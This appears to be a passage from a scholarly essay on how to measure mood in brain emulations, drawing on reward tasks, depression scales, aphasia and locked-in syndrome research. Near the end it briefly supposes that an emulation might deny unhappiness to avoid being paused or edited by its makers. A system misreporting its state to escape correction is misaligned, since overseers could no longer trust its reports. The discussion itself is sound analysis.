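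Testers could check part of this premise. If an emulation's bias grew as the rewards became more unequal, as the rats' bias did, rewards would at least be affecting its choices. Testers could also vary the software's settings. Linssen and Koene suggest comparing versions of a model that differ in numerical precision or in the length of the time step, since steps that are too long can make neurons fire in artificial synchrony. If a weak bias rose to normal strength with shorter steps, the long steps must have weakened it. They might have done so by putting the emulation in low mood, so testers could not assume that the weak bias was harmless.

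Testing an emulation's mood could also involve circular reasoning. Linssen and Koene define an emulation's fidelity as how closely its behaviour matches the donor's. They would measure this with a large set of tests, and they expect builders to adjust their models to improve the match. If builders adjust an emulation until it has the donor's response bias, the matching bias is no longer evidence that its mood also matches. For the mood tasks to provide that evidence, builders would have to keep them out of the adjustment process.

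The task's timing would also have to match the emulation's speed. According to Schons, a basic model at the scale of the human brain ran 120 times slower than real time on about 14,000 graphics processors. At that speed, a mouth meant to appear for 100 milliseconds would have to stay on the screen for 12 seconds by the laboratory clock, and the half-hour task would take 60 hours. With the normal timing, each mouth would appear for less than a thousandth of a second of the emulation's time.

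### Other influences on the score

Factors other than mood change the score even in living people. In Daniel-Watanabe and colleagues' study of the ambiguous midpoint task, IQ and age each had about as much influence on the score as depression. Emulation could add other influences, such as faulty senses. Linssen and Koene also expect the experience of becoming an emulation to change a person's personality, needs and desires.

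The premise is stronger than it needs to be, though. Testers have to identify the likely influences on the score other than mood and measure them well enough to rule them out or allow for them, but they don't have to show that mood is the only influence.

### Three emulations with a weak response bias

An emulation could finish the reward task with a response bias near zero because it sees a blurred image, has no use for the money on offer, or is in low mood.

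Blurred mouths would not be enough to explain the weak bias. When Kangas and colleagues reduced the difference between their two lines from 400 pixels to 25, the rats' discriminability fell steeply, but their response bias did not change significantly, and they remained 13 to 18 percentage points more accurate with the rich line. The experiment used only eight rats, so it could have missed a modest effect. *Reward Learning, Neurocognition, Social Cognition, and Symptomatology in Psychosis* similarly reports that patients with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder had poorer discriminability than healthy people, but no detectable difference in response bias.

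A subject with poor vision can still learn that one key earns more. But the human task announces each reward in writing, and an emulation with very poor vision might be unable to read the message, which would leave it no reason to prefer either key. Testers could announce the rewards aloud and make the mouths more different until the emulation got about 75 to 85 per cent right, as healthy people do. If it then developed a bias towards the key that earns more, poor vision was probably why it hadn't shown one before.

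An emulation with low discriminability could still have low mood, since Dillon and colleagues' depressed patients were also slow to take in evidence about the mouths. Adjusting the difficulty and testing again is therefore safer than attributing a weak bias to poor vision.

The emulation with no use for money can still see the mouths clearly. Testers could let it choose between money and other rewards, such as music or a conversation with an old friend, then repeat the task with the reward it chose most often. The task doesn't require money. *Investigation of reward learning and feedback sensitivity in non-clinical participants* used points, and *Measuring Social Motivation Using Signal Detection and Reward Responsiveness* adapted the design to study social motivation. If the emulation developed a normal bias when working for music, it was probably just indifferent to money.

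A choice between rewards shows only which one a subject prefers. Someone with anhedonia might prefer music to money without wanting either very much. Testers would also need to know how hard the emulation would work for the music, for example how long it would keep sorting shapes to hear another song.

*Apathy in small vessel cerebrovascular disease* gives some evidence that choices about effort and reward can separate indifference from low mood. Patients with damage to the brain's small blood vessels decided whether to accept rewards that required effort. The more apathetic patients were slower to build up evidence in favour of accepting. The more depressed patients needed more evidence before making either decision, though this result was not very strong (p = 0.033).

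The emulation in low mood would show a weak bias whatever the reward. To check whether it can still learn and act on what it has learned, testers could give it a version of the task with no rewards, in which one mouth appears three times as often as the other. People tend to favour an answer that is usually right. If the emulation did the same, its difficulty would seem to be specific to rewards.

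| Cause of the weak bias | Discriminability | Choice between rewards | Bias when working for its preferred reward | Task without rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred image | Low | Normal, if testers describe the options aloud | Normal once the mouths are clear and the rewards are spoken | Poor until the mouths are clear |
| No use for money | Normal | Passes over money and works for something else | Normal | Normal |
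| Low mood | Normal or somewhat low | May have a favourite, but does little to get it | Weak | Normal, perhaps slow |

These causes can occur together. An emulation with blurred vision may also be miserable, possibly because it can't see well. A harder case is a fault in the simulated dopamine system that stops rewards from influencing choices without affecting mood. An emulation with this fault could give the same results as the one in low mood on every measure in the table. The controls can rule out poor vision and the wrong reward, but they can't distinguish low mood from this fault.

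### What to compare the score with

Norms from living people are a poor standard for judging an emulation's score. The average bias in Cheng and colleagues' sample was 0.07, a third of the 0.21 that Harvard students with few symptoms reached by the end of the task. The two studies differed in the length of the task and in whom they tested, so even a living person's score needs to be compared with norms from similar people who did the same version. Linssen and Koene note that norms can mislead when a person's culture differs from that of the norm group. An emulation's circumstances would differ from that group's far more than one culture differs from another.

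The donor's own scores from before the scan would be a better baseline. Linssen and Koene point out that if the donor was dyslexic, an accurate emulation should be dyslexic too. Similarly, if the donor never showed much response bias, a weak bias in the emulation is not a reason for concern.

But the donor may have been in a bad state when they did the tasks. Linssen and Koene think the most likely route to an emulation is high-resolution microscopy of brain tissue, which a donor would not survive with present methods. Many donors might therefore already be dying. Illness, medication or fear of the procedure could have lowered their scores, and an emulation in low mood might then match its donor's scores and appear to be fine. Ideally, donors would do the tasks several times, starting years earlier while they were well, and record their mood and health at each session.

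Linssen and Koene suggest testing an emulation as soon as it starts running, before its new life has had time to change it. That makes sense for checking how accurate the copy is, but checks on the emulation's mood would have to continue after that.

### How large a change has to be

Two scores from the same subject will usually differ even if nothing has changed. *suddengains*, a paper on software for finding sudden improvements during therapy, gives a standard formula from Jacobson and Truax for deciding when a difference is too large to put down to measurement error:

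smallest reliable change = 1.96 × SD × √(2(1 − r))

SD is the standard deviation of scores between people, and r is the test-retest reliability. SD × √(1 − r) estimates the error in one score. The formula includes the 2 because both scores contain error. If there has been no real change, about 95 per cent of differences between the two scores will be smaller than the result.

This gives the change of about 1.8 standard deviations mentioned earlier for response bias, which has a reliability of 0.59. It gives about 2.0 for the ambiguous midpoint task, using Pike and colleagues' reliability of 0.48.

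These are very large changes. If the standard deviation of response bias is 0.19, as in Cheng and colleagues' sample, a subject's bias must change by about 0.34. A subject who began with the average bias of 0.07 would have to fall to −0.27, strongly favouring the less rewarded key. Losing the average bias entirely would be a change of only 0.07, about a fifth of what the formula requires. In the midpoint task, a subject who began by pressing the high-reward key for 21 of the 40 medium circles would have to drop to about 7.

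Testers could accept a lower standard of proof. *Longitudinal neurobehavioral profiles in children and young adults* used multipliers of 1.28 and 1.64 in place of 1.96. With 1.28, the smallest reliable change in response bias is about 1.2 standard deviations, and about one in ten unchanged subjects will appear to have got worse. That false alarm rate is reasonable if an apparent decline leads to another test, but not if it leads to an edit to the emulation's brain.

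Repeated testing is more useful. If the errors in different sessions are independent, averaging four sessions before a suspected change and four after it halves the threshold, to about 0.9 standard deviations. With eight sessions on each side, the threshold falls to about 0.63, roughly the gap between depressed and healthy people in the meta-analysis. Even then, a real fall of that size would exceed the threshold only about half the time. *Test-retest reliability of a smartphone-based approach-avoidance task* reports that averaging several measurements of people's tendency to approach or avoid emotional faces raised reliability from 0.25 to 0.73.

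Better tasks would help too. *The Ambiguous Cue Task* reports test-retest correlations of 0.61 to 0.69 over two weeks for another test of how people interpret ambiguous cues. At 0.69, the smallest reliable change is about 1.5 standard deviations. More trials per session would probably not lower that figure much, because the task's consistency within a session was already above 0.9.

Repeating a test gives the subject practice, which can raise the score. *Psychometric Properties and Validation of the EMOTICOM Test Battery* reports results from 49 healthy Danes who did a set of face tasks twice. Their accuracy rose from 63 to 70 per cent for angry faces and from 86 to 90 per cent for happy ones, but did not improve for fearful ones. Because practice helped most with anger, it could make a subject seem more sensitive to negative expressions.

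*Cognitive Sequelae of Silent Ischemic Lesions Following Carotid Artery Stenting* corrects for practice by subtracting the average gain of an untreated comparison group. If an emulation's accuracy for angry faces rose from 63 to 66 per cent, its corrected change would be −4 points, because the Danes gained 7. Given the spread and reliability of the Danish scores, the smallest reliable change is about 22 points, so chance could easily explain this shortfall. The correction also assumes that an emulation benefits from practice as much as a living person does. An emulation that remembers the donor's sessions will already have had some practice before its first test.

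Pike and colleagues left two weeks between sessions so that people would be less tired and remember less of the task, while their moods probably wouldn't change much. An emulation running 120 times slower than real time would take more than four and a half years to experience two weeks.

Testers could avoid practice effects by saving the emulation's state before the task, then restoring it before each repeat and changing the order of the trials. The emulation would not remember the earlier runs. Averaging many runs would remove most of the chance variation within a session but none of the variation from day to day, because every run would start from the same moment. This would also mean putting a possibly miserable subject through the task many times and erasing its memory of each run.

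### Function and feeling

If all four premises were true and the controls had ruled out every other explanation, testers would know that rewards influence this emulation's choices as weakly as they influence those of some depressed people. That would describe how the emulation functions, but it wouldn't show that the emulation feels anything. Even in living subjects, Kangas and colleagues don't equate performance on the task with anhedonia.

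Very simple programs that no one would think are depressed can produce the same scores. Dillon and colleagues checked their two models of the reward task, one with four adjustable settings and the other with five, by simulating 500 sessions per patient with each model. Between them, the simulations reproduced much of what the depressed patients had done.

A task score is meant as evidence about whether a system's experiences are bad, if it has any. It isn't meant to settle whether the system has experiences. That depends on how closely the whole system resembles a human brain in its organisation and behaviour, and a program with five settings hardly resembles one at all.

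Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a particular emulation has experiences, and a 40 per cent chance that it is in low mood if it does. The chance that it is suffering from low mood is then 12 per cent. Finding a response bias that is 1.5 times as likely in low mood as otherwise would raise the 40 per cent to 50 and the overall chance to 15 per cent. The chance that the emulation has experiences would stay at 30 per cent, and someone who put that chance at zero would have no reason to act on any score.

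The case for putting the probability that an emulation has feelings well above zero rests on treating functional likeness as evidence of feeling. We already infer other people's feelings, which we can't observe directly, from the fact that they behave as we do and have brains like ours. An accurate emulation would share the brain's organisation but not its material. That is enough if the neuron-replacement argument behind AMP is right. But the likeness could mislead us if, as Mandelbaum argues, the material may matter. Linssen and Koene note that people disagree about which capacities give a being moral status, and better mood tests would not resolve that disagreement.

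Because it is an open question whether a task score would mean the same in an emulation, the evidence needed to act on a score should depend on how much harm the action would do if the score were misleading. Fixing an emulation's blurred vision or offering it something it likes better than money would do little harm even if it felt nothing, so a weak bias is reason enough to do either. This is in the spirit of Sandberg's advice to assume that an emulation can suffer. Rewriting its reward system could destroy something that was working properly, and a score from the reward task is far too weak a reason to do that.

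## Depression rating scales and their versions for people who cannot speak

Doctors diagnose depression by asking patients how they feel, often with a rating scale, rather than by giving them reward tasks. The patients' answers are usually much better evidence than a task score. A rating scale may therefore be the best way to learn about an emulation's mood, if the emulation has enough language to answer and enough of a body for the questions to make sense.

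### Scales that depend on the patient's answers

On a self-report scale, patients answer the questions themselves. The PHQ-9, which McKenzie and colleagues compared with their face task, has one question for each of the nine symptoms in the American diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode. Patients say how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from "not at all" (0) to "nearly every day" (3), so the total runs from 0 to 27. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* gives 5, 10, 15 and 20 as the lowest totals for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe symptoms. The Beck Depression Inventory is longer, with 21 items and a maximum total of 63.

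A PHQ-9 total of 10 or more is the usual sign of possible depression. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites a meta-analysis by Negeri and colleagues that compared the questionnaire with diagnostic interviews in 44,503 people. At this cut-off, the questionnaire's sensitivity (the share of depressed people who score 10 or more) and specificity (the share of other people who score below 10) were both 0.85. In a group of 100 people of whom 20 are depressed, 17 of the 20 would score 10 or more, but so would 12 of the other 80.

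A questionnaire total of 10 or more is nearly six times as likely in a depressed person as in someone who is not depressed, while a response bias one standard deviation below the healthy average is only about 1.5 times as likely. Part of the questionnaire's advantage arises because the interviewers who made the diagnoses also relied on what people told them. Someone who misdescribes their mood on the questionnaire will probably misdescribe it in the interview too.

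On clinician scales, an interviewer decides the scores. The best known are the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, which usually has 17 scored items, and the Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), which has ten. Interviewers can consider a slumped posture or slow speech, but they still depend largely on what the patient says. One MADRS item, apparent sadness, covers how the patient looks, but others cover things nobody else can see, such as inner tension and pessimistic thoughts.

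These scales work well in many people with brain damage. *Validity of evaluation scales for post-stroke depression*, a 2024 meta-analysis, gives the Hamilton scale a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.85 in the chronic phase after a stroke. The figures were 0.92 and 0.81 for the Beck inventory, 0.85 and 0.82 for the MADRS, and 0.75 and 0.86 for the PHQ-9. Each estimate comes from only three or four studies, so the differences between the scales are uncertain.

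The main anhedonia questionnaires also use self-report. The Snaith-Hamilton Pleasure Scale has 14 statements about whether the person would enjoy things such as a favourite meal, a warm bath or the smell of fresh bread. The Temporal Experience of Pleasure Scale scores looking forward to a pleasure separately from enjoying it at the time. The Dimensional Anhedonia Rating Scale (DARS) asks people to name their own favourite pastimes, foods, social activities and sensations, then to rate how much they want and enjoy them. An emulation that could not taste or smell would get a worse score on the Snaith-Hamilton scale even if it enjoyed everything available to it. The DARS would be easier to adapt, because the emulation could choose its own examples.

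### The PHQ-9 without a body

Several PHQ-9 questions assume that the person sleeps, eats and gets tired. An emulation might do none of these.

| PHQ-9 symptom | Would the question still apply to an emulation? |
|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure in doing things | Yes, if it has things to do |
| Feeling down, depressed or hopeless | Yes |
| Sleeping badly or too much | Only if the model includes sleep |
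| Tiredness or lack of energy | Perhaps, if the model includes whatever makes people tired |
| Poor appetite or overeating | Only if it has simulated meals and signals from a stomach |
| Feeling like a failure | Yes |
| Trouble concentrating | Yes, but a software fault could cause it |
| Slowness or restlessness that others notice | Only if it has a body or a voice, and a fault could cause it |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | Yes, but the meaning may have changed |

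The last question is about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. The donor may already have died, and the emulation may know that its makers can pause it and start it again. It could think about death every day because of its situation, not because it is depressed.

Leaving the three bodily questions in could produce a false alarm. If an emulation never slept, never felt hungry and had no sense of physical energy, it might honestly answer "nearly every day" to all three. It would then score 9 points without being unhappy, and answering "several days" to just one other question would bring it to the cut-off.

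Leaving the three questions out has the opposite effect, because the maximum score falls from 27 to 18 while the cutoff stays at 10. A depressed emulation would have to score 56 per cent of the maximum to reach the cutoff, whereas a living person needs 37 per cent.

Researchers could reduce the cut-off in proportion, to 10 × 18/27 = 6.7, or 7 in practice. They could not work out the new cut-off's accuracy from the full scale's, because people with the same total can have very different symptoms. Suppose one patient scores 3 for sleep, 3 for tiredness, 2 for appetite, 1 for interest and 1 for low mood, and another scores 3 for interest, 3 for low mood, 2 for feeling like a failure and 2 for concentration. Both score 10 on the full scale, but without the bodily questions the first scores 2 and the second still scores 10. To find out how often a cut-off of 7 is right, researchers would have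 to compare the six-question version with diagnoses again.

Studies of brain injury give some reason to think that a shorter scale could work. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of mood and depression measures*, describe a study by Cohen and colleagues of 381 people with traumatic brain injury. With the bodily items removed, the PHQ-9 had a correlation of 0.92, presumably with the full questionnaire. Some of that correlation is inevitable, because the short version is part of the long one. Another team tested 315 patients on a neurological rehabilitation unit and removed the questions about appetite, sleep and interest in sex from the Beck inventory, because the remaining 18 items fitted together better as a measure of one thing.

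Even the full PHQ-9 needs different cut-offs in different groups. *The validity and reliability of the PHQ-9 on screening of depression* found that the best cut-off for neurology patients was 5, and that a cut-off of 10 missed nearly half of those with depression. *PHQ-9 and PHQ-2 for Screening Depression in Chinese Rural Elderly* found a best cut-off of 8, and *Utility of the PHQ-9 to identify major depressive disorder in adult patients* found one of 14 in Spanish primary care. Because the best cut-off varies this much among living people, a cut-off for emulations can't simply be calculated.

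A better option is to use only the first two questions, about interest and low mood, which form the PHQ-2, a questionnaire validated in its own right. Neither question mentions the body. In the meta-analysis of chronic stroke patients, the PHQ-2 had a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.90, much the same as the PHQ-9. Its cut-off still comes from living people, however.

### Observer-rated scales

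All these scales require a good deal of thought and language. Rose and colleagues point out that patients have to reflect on the past, compare moods, and understand abstract ideas such as intensity and normality. People with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, may be unable to do this.

Rose and colleagues searched for mood measures suitable for people whose brain injuries had severely impaired their thinking and communication. They found 19 papers on 25 measures, with 2,914 participants, and could not recommend any self-report measure for this group. Many papers described patients as severely injured based on the original injury, although those patients had recovered enough to fill in questionnaires or answer questions by telephone.

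The review tentatively recommended two observer-rated scales, on which someone who knows or watches the patient gives the scores. The recommendation rests on one study, by Laures-Gore and colleagues, of 25 stroke patients with aphasia, only five of whom had severe or very severe aphasia. Scores on the two scales correlated at 0.71, but the researchers did not compare either scale with a diagnostic interview. The correlation alone does not show that the scales measure depression, because the general effects of a stroke could raise scores on both.

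In the Stroke Aphasic Depression Questionnaire (SADQ), a carer or nurse reports how often the patient did certain things in the past week. Strokengine's *Stroke Aphasic Depression Questionnaire (SADQ)* lists weeping, refusing meals and taking sleeping tablets as examples. The original has 21 items, and a ten-item version, the SADQ-10, takes about two minutes. Each item scores from 0 to 3, so the ten-item total runs from 0 to 30.

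*The utility of the Stroke Aphasia Depression Questionnaire (SADQ)* (2004) tested the SADQ-10 in 65 stroke patients without significant aphasia. At a cut-off of 14, the scale had a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.77. The researchers needed patients who could answer questions, because they compared the observers' scores with the patients' own answers. The same limitation affects much of the evidence on scales for people who can't speak.

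A hospital version, the SADQH-10, has reworded items, such as one on whether patients *indicated* that they had aches and pains, rather than complained of them. The full 21-item hospital version also covers whether they looked after their appearance as far as they were physically able. Testers could similarly reword items for an emulation, but they would need a new cut-off. In a study by Bennett and colleagues, the best cut-off for the SADQH-10 was 6, less than half that for the SADQ-10. The cut-off of 6 had a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.78, but these were measured against a self-report questionnaire that only patients without communication problems had completed.

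The largest study of patients with aphasia, Lim and Chan's *Depression in Hospitalised Aphasic Stroke Patients* (2026), used the records of 236 patients at a stroke centre in Singapore to compare SADQH-10 scores with a psychiatrist's diagnosis. At a cut-off of 7, the scale identified 15 of the 27 patients whom the psychiatrist had diagnosed with a mood disorder (sensitivity 0.56) and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 209 (specificity 0.96). Lim and Chan estimate that a patient with a high score has about a 60 per cent chance of depression, and a patient with a low score less than a 5 per cent chance.

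These figures may be too favourable, because the psychiatrist knew the screening results when making the diagnosis. The rate of diagnosis, about 11 per cent, is also surprisingly low, since most estimates suggest that at least a third of stroke survivors become depressed. Lim and Chan acknowledge that the service may have missed cases, but they argue that other researchers have counted apathy as depression. Researchers cannot settle this by asking patients with severe aphasia, so they have to check one observer's rating against another observer's judgement.

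Lim and Chan also tested the Signs of Depression Scale, which has six yes-or-no questions for a carer. In 145 patients in Singapore, a cut-off of 4 had a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95. The scale did much worse in a Dutch study that Rose and colleagues include. In 53 stroke patients with impaired communication, a cut-off of 2 had a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.40. The chance that a randomly chosen depressed patient would score higher than a randomly chosen patient without depression was 81 per cent in Singapore but only 58 per cent in the Dutch study, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

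The other scale that Rose and colleagues recommend is the Aphasic Depression Rating Scale (ADRS), which hospital staff fill in. Its nine items come from the Hamilton scale, the MADRS and a French scale of slowed movement. Strokengine's *Aphasic Depression Rating Scale (ADRS)* describes the scoring, which has a maximum of 32. Apparent sadness carries the most points, from 0 to 6, with 6 for someone who looks miserable all the time. The other items are broken sleep, anxious behaviour, bodily signs of anxiety, stomach and bowel symptoms, preoccupation with health, weight loss, an immobile face and tiredness.

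*Validation of the aphasic depression rating scale* (Benaim and colleagues, 2004) reports results from 80 stroke patients, 59 of them with aphasia. A cut-off of 9 had a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.71 against a psychiatrist's diagnosis, so a score above the cut-off is about three times as likely in a depressed patient as in one without depression. Rose and colleagues list the cut-off as 19, apparently by mistake.

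The Cornell Scale for Depression in Dementia is for people who can still answer questions about themselves, though perhaps incompletely. It has 19 items, each scored from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 38. A clinician normally interviews both the patient and a carer before scoring the items. *Depression in Alzheimer's Disease* reports that experts preferred it to other scales for patients with dementia. The paper also notes that older people often play down their symptoms or put them down to age, and that relatives can fill in what is missing.

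Its cut-offs also vary. *The validity of the Meaning in Life in Persons with Dementia Questionnaire* treats 10 or more as probable major depression, while *Long-term effects of a 12 weeks high-intensity functional exercise program* uses more than 7, based on a study in Norwegian nursing homes. *Measures to assess commonly experienced symptoms for people with dementia* describes a version that staff complete from whatever information they have, without interviewing the patient. Compared with psychiatrists' diagnoses of 112 residents, it had a sensitivity of only 0.33 and a specificity of 0.86. This version also changed the wording and the answer options, among other things, so the missing interview may not be the only reason for the low sensitivity. Still, it missed two thirds of the depressed residents, so a low score on such a scale would not be good evidence that an emulation unable to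 speak was well.

The table collects the results for observers' ratings.

| Scale | People tested | Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADQ-10 | 65 stroke patients without significant aphasia | 14 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| SADQH-10, Bennett and colleagues | 79 stroke patients who could complete a questionnaire | 6 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| SADQH-10, Lim and Chan | 236 stroke patients with aphasia | 7 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
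| Signs of Depression Scale, Lim and Chan | 145 stroke patients with aphasia | 4 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Signs of Depression Scale, Dutch study | 53 stroke patients with impaired communication | 2 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| ADRS | 80 stroke patients, 59 with aphasia | 9 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Cornell scale, staff version | 112 care home residents | Not stated | 0.33 | 0.86 |

### Pictures in place of words

Picture scales let people with little language report their own mood. The Depression Intensity Scale Circles show six circles, each with more dark shading than the last, and the patient points to the one that matches how depressed they feel. On a visual analogue mood scale, the patient marks a position on a line, often between two drawn faces. The Single Item Mood Scale has one version with emotional faces and another with the numbers 1 to 10.

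Picture scales avoid long sentences, but the subject still has to understand what the pictures mean, for example that a darker circle stands for deeper depression. Noone, in a thesis at Vanderbilt University, points out that self-assessment of depression often requires people to understand speech and interpret pictures.

There is little evidence that the scales work in severely impaired people. The circles were meant for such people, but the 114 patients in the first study of them could also complete the Beck inventory. Their choices of circle correlated with their Beck scores at 0.66. In Bennett and colleagues' stroke patients, a visual analogue scale correlated less well with a depression questionnaire, at 0.36. In 61 people with traumatic brain injury, both the face and number versions of the Single Item Mood Scale correlated with a diagnosis of depression at about 0.5, but scores were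 not stable when people repeated the scale.

Some researchers are trying to improve these scales by involving patients in the design. *Measuring affective symptoms of depression in aphasia* describes a tool for reporting mood repeatedly during daily life. Fifteen people with aphasia took part in focus groups and individual interviews about which symptoms mattered most and how to ask about them. Their aphasia ranged from mild to severe, so some people with severe aphasia can discuss their feelings with enough help.

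Testers could check whether an emulation understood a picture scale by first asking it to rate other people's moods. If it understood the scale, it should pick very different circles after watching a short silent film of a child opening a present and one of a man at a funeral. Testers could also reverse the order of the circles, in case it preferred one side.

### When only yes and no remain

People can lose speech without losing language. Those with locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a stroke in the brainstem, are conscious but almost completely paralysed. They understand what people say and typically answer by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. An emulation could have a similar problem if its language was intact but its connection to a simulated mouth failed.

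In *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) asked patients with locked-in syndrome to rate their well-being from −5 to +5. Each patient set the ends of the scale from memory, with +5 for the best period of their life before the illness and −5 for the worst period they had ever had. Of the 65 patients in the analysis, 47 (72 per cent) rated themselves at 0 or above, and Bruno and colleagues classed them as happy. Their median rating was +3, and the median for the other 18 was −4.

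The 72 per cent figure has serious limitations. Patients who chose 0, exactly halfway between the best and worst times of their lives, counted as happy. More than half of the patients had regained some speech, so not all of them were cut off from conversation. Of the 168 members of a patients' association whom the researchers wrote to, 77 did not reply and 26 left out essential answers. The true share of happy people among those invited could therefore be anywhere from 28 per cent, if none of these 103 people was happy, to 89 per cent, if all of them were.

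The missing patients were probably less happy on average. Patients who left out essential answers had more pain than those who gave them, and people in despair may be less likely to return a questionnaire or join an association. Patients also answered through a helper, whom they may have wanted to please. Bruno and colleagues think most of these biases would have made the group look happier than it was. Half of the patients classed as happy did not want to be resuscitated if their hearts stopped, which makes their ratings harder to interpret.

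But the survey does show that locked-in life need not be miserable, because dozens of people living it said theirs was not. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, followed 39 patients for six years. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly three quarters reported a stable or improved quality of life, and patients' physical handicap at the start did not predict their quality of life at the end. This result may again be too positive, because it includes only people who survived and stayed in contact.

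Bruno and colleagues' rating scale would suit an emulation well because the emulation should remember the best and worst periods of the donor's life, and the scale doesn't mention sleep, food or movement. Testers could find the emulation's rating among the 11 points from −5 to +5 with four yes-or-no questions, each halving the range. They could start by asking whether life now is better than halfway between the two remembered periods. One wrong answer would make the result wrong, so they would have to repeat the questions in a different order. The scale also depends on accurate memories, because if the emulation remembered the donor's past as happier than it was, the present would look worse by comparison.

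Before asking about mood, testers should check that the subject can answer yes-or-no questions reliably. They could draw many questions with known answers from the donor's life. Someone answering ten of these at random would get them all right only about once in a thousand attempts. Some subjects would fail this check. In a Swedish study by Laska and colleagues, 29 per cent of stroke patients with aphasia could not give reliable yes-or-no answers.

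Testers would also have to ask about specific problems, because a person who can only answer yes or no can't easily bring up a new subject. In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients reported pain, and most of those 25 had not told clinical staff about it.

### Answers from brain activity

Some patients can't even blink to answer a question but can still respond by imagining something. Researchers ask the patient to imagine playing tennis, then visiting their home, and look for the different patterns of brain activity that these tasks produce in healthy people. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* reports that, in the first large study, about 10 per cent of patients who seemed to be awake but unaware could reliably produce these patterns. In 2010, Monti and colleagues used the method to communicate with a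 patient, who answered simple yes-or-no questions by imagining tennis for one answer and moving around a familiar place for the other.

Bodien and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, tested 353 adults with brain scans, scalp recordings of electrical activity, or both. Among patients who showed no visible response to commands, 25 per cent responded in their brain activity. The tests also missed more than 60 per cent of the patients who could visibly follow commands, finding no response in their brain activity.

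So failing to respond on the scan is weak evidence that a patient can't understand. If the tests missed the same proportion of the silent patients and gave no false alarms, about two thirds of those patients could follow commands. That estimate is speculative because the two groups may differ in brain damage and in how long they can concentrate.

This kind of test would be easier with an emulation. Its engineers could read the activity of every simulated neuron directly and compare it with scans taken before the emulation was made, while the donor imagined playing tennis. A clear response would show that the emulation understood the instruction, even if it had no working body or voice. To find out how it felt, testers would still have to have it answer yes or no with the two kinds of imagery, check its answers with control questions, and then ask about mood.

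It would be a mistake to skip that last step and assume that a silent emulation felt like the patients in Bruno and colleagues' survey. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre concluded from the survey that it would be unwise to make assumptions about the mental state of patients who only seem to be vegetative. Patients who had regained no speech were more often unhappy than those who had regained some. A person who can't communicate at all might be worse off than either group, or might have adapted in ways that others can't see.

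### What an observer could see in an emulation

Testers might use observer-rated scales for an emulation that could not answer at all, but an observer would have almost nothing to score if the emulation consisted only of a brain model and a text window. On the ADRS, 14 of the 32 points are for sleep, bodily signs of anxiety, digestion, weight and tiredness. Another 14 are for sadness, anxiety and slowness, which staff judge mainly from the patient's face, gaze and speech. The remaining 4 are for preoccupation with health.

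Giving the emulation an animated face might not help. If the model was badly linked to the face, the face might be rigid and downcast all day. That would score 4 points for immobility and 6 for looking miserable, enough to exceed the cut-off of 9 whatever the emulation felt. A face that smiled by default would make the score too low if the emulation was depressed.

Crying is an unreliable sign of low mood even in living patients. Brain damage can cause pseudobulbar affect, a condition in which people have sudden fits of crying or laughing that don't match what they feel. A nurse filling in the SADQ would still record the crying as a weeping spell. An accurate emulation of a donor with this condition should have it too, and a faulty emulation of a healthy donor might develop it.

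Observers also bring their own expectations. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reports that patients' quality of life is better than carers and relatives tend to assume. Stroke patients' families made a similar mistake in one study reviewed by Rose and colleagues. Carers rated 30 patients on the Signs of Depression Scale and put 22 of them above the cut-off. The reported accuracy implies that a diagnostic interview found only about ten of the 30 to be depressed. The carers detected nine of these, but also counted 13 of the other 20 as depressed.

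People who imagine that life as an emulation must be unbearable could easily make the same mistake. The donor's family would be best able to notice that the emulation had stopped making its usual jokes, but they might also be grieving for the donor and read misery into its behaviour. Testers could record the emulation in an environment with its favourite music, books and company, and ask both a relative and a stranger to rate the recording. The stranger should not know that the subject is an emulation. If only the relative saw signs of depression, testers would need to find out whether the relative had noticed a real change from the donor or was reacting to the idea of what the donor had become.

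## Self-report when insight is impaired

Picture scales and yes-or-no questions can help people who have lost their words, but not people who haven't noticed that they are miserable. Someone in low mood might say "I'm fine" for any of four reasons, which can look the same from outside:

- Not understanding the question. After some strokes, people speak fluently but follow little of what they hear (Wernicke's aphasia). A man with this condition hears "Have you been sad?", recognises a friendly tone, and says "Yes, fine, very good."
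- Not finding the words. A woman with Broca's aphasia understands the question and knows that she is wretched, but she can produce only a few words, and the one that comes out is "good".
- Not noticing the state. A man with Alzheimer's disease cries most afternoons and no longer sees his friends. He tells the doctor that he is in good spirits, and he means it.
- Noticing it but denying it. A woman feels her depression returning and tells her doctor that she is well, because she is afraid of going back into hospital.

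An emulation could fail in any of these ways. It would have a motive to deny being unhappy if it thought its makers would pause or edit it for admitting it.

Ordinary language tests can detect poor comprehension and trouble finding words, because the tester knows the right answers. Unawareness and denial leave language intact, so a tester would need other evidence of the subject's mood to detect them. Unawareness and denial may also overlap. Gallingani, Tondelli and colleagues (*The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias*, 2025) discuss the hypothesis that unawareness of illness is partly a psychological defence against distress. Zilli and Damasceno (*Anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease*, 2007) gave 21 patients questionnaires about self-consciousness and denial of illness and found that neither was related to depression, but a group that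 small could easily have hidden a link.

### The case for believing an emulation

The argument for trusting what an emulation says about its mood has three steps:

1. The donor's reports of their mood were usually caused by their mood.
2. A faithful emulation keeps the causal route from mood to report.
3. This emulation is faithful along that route.

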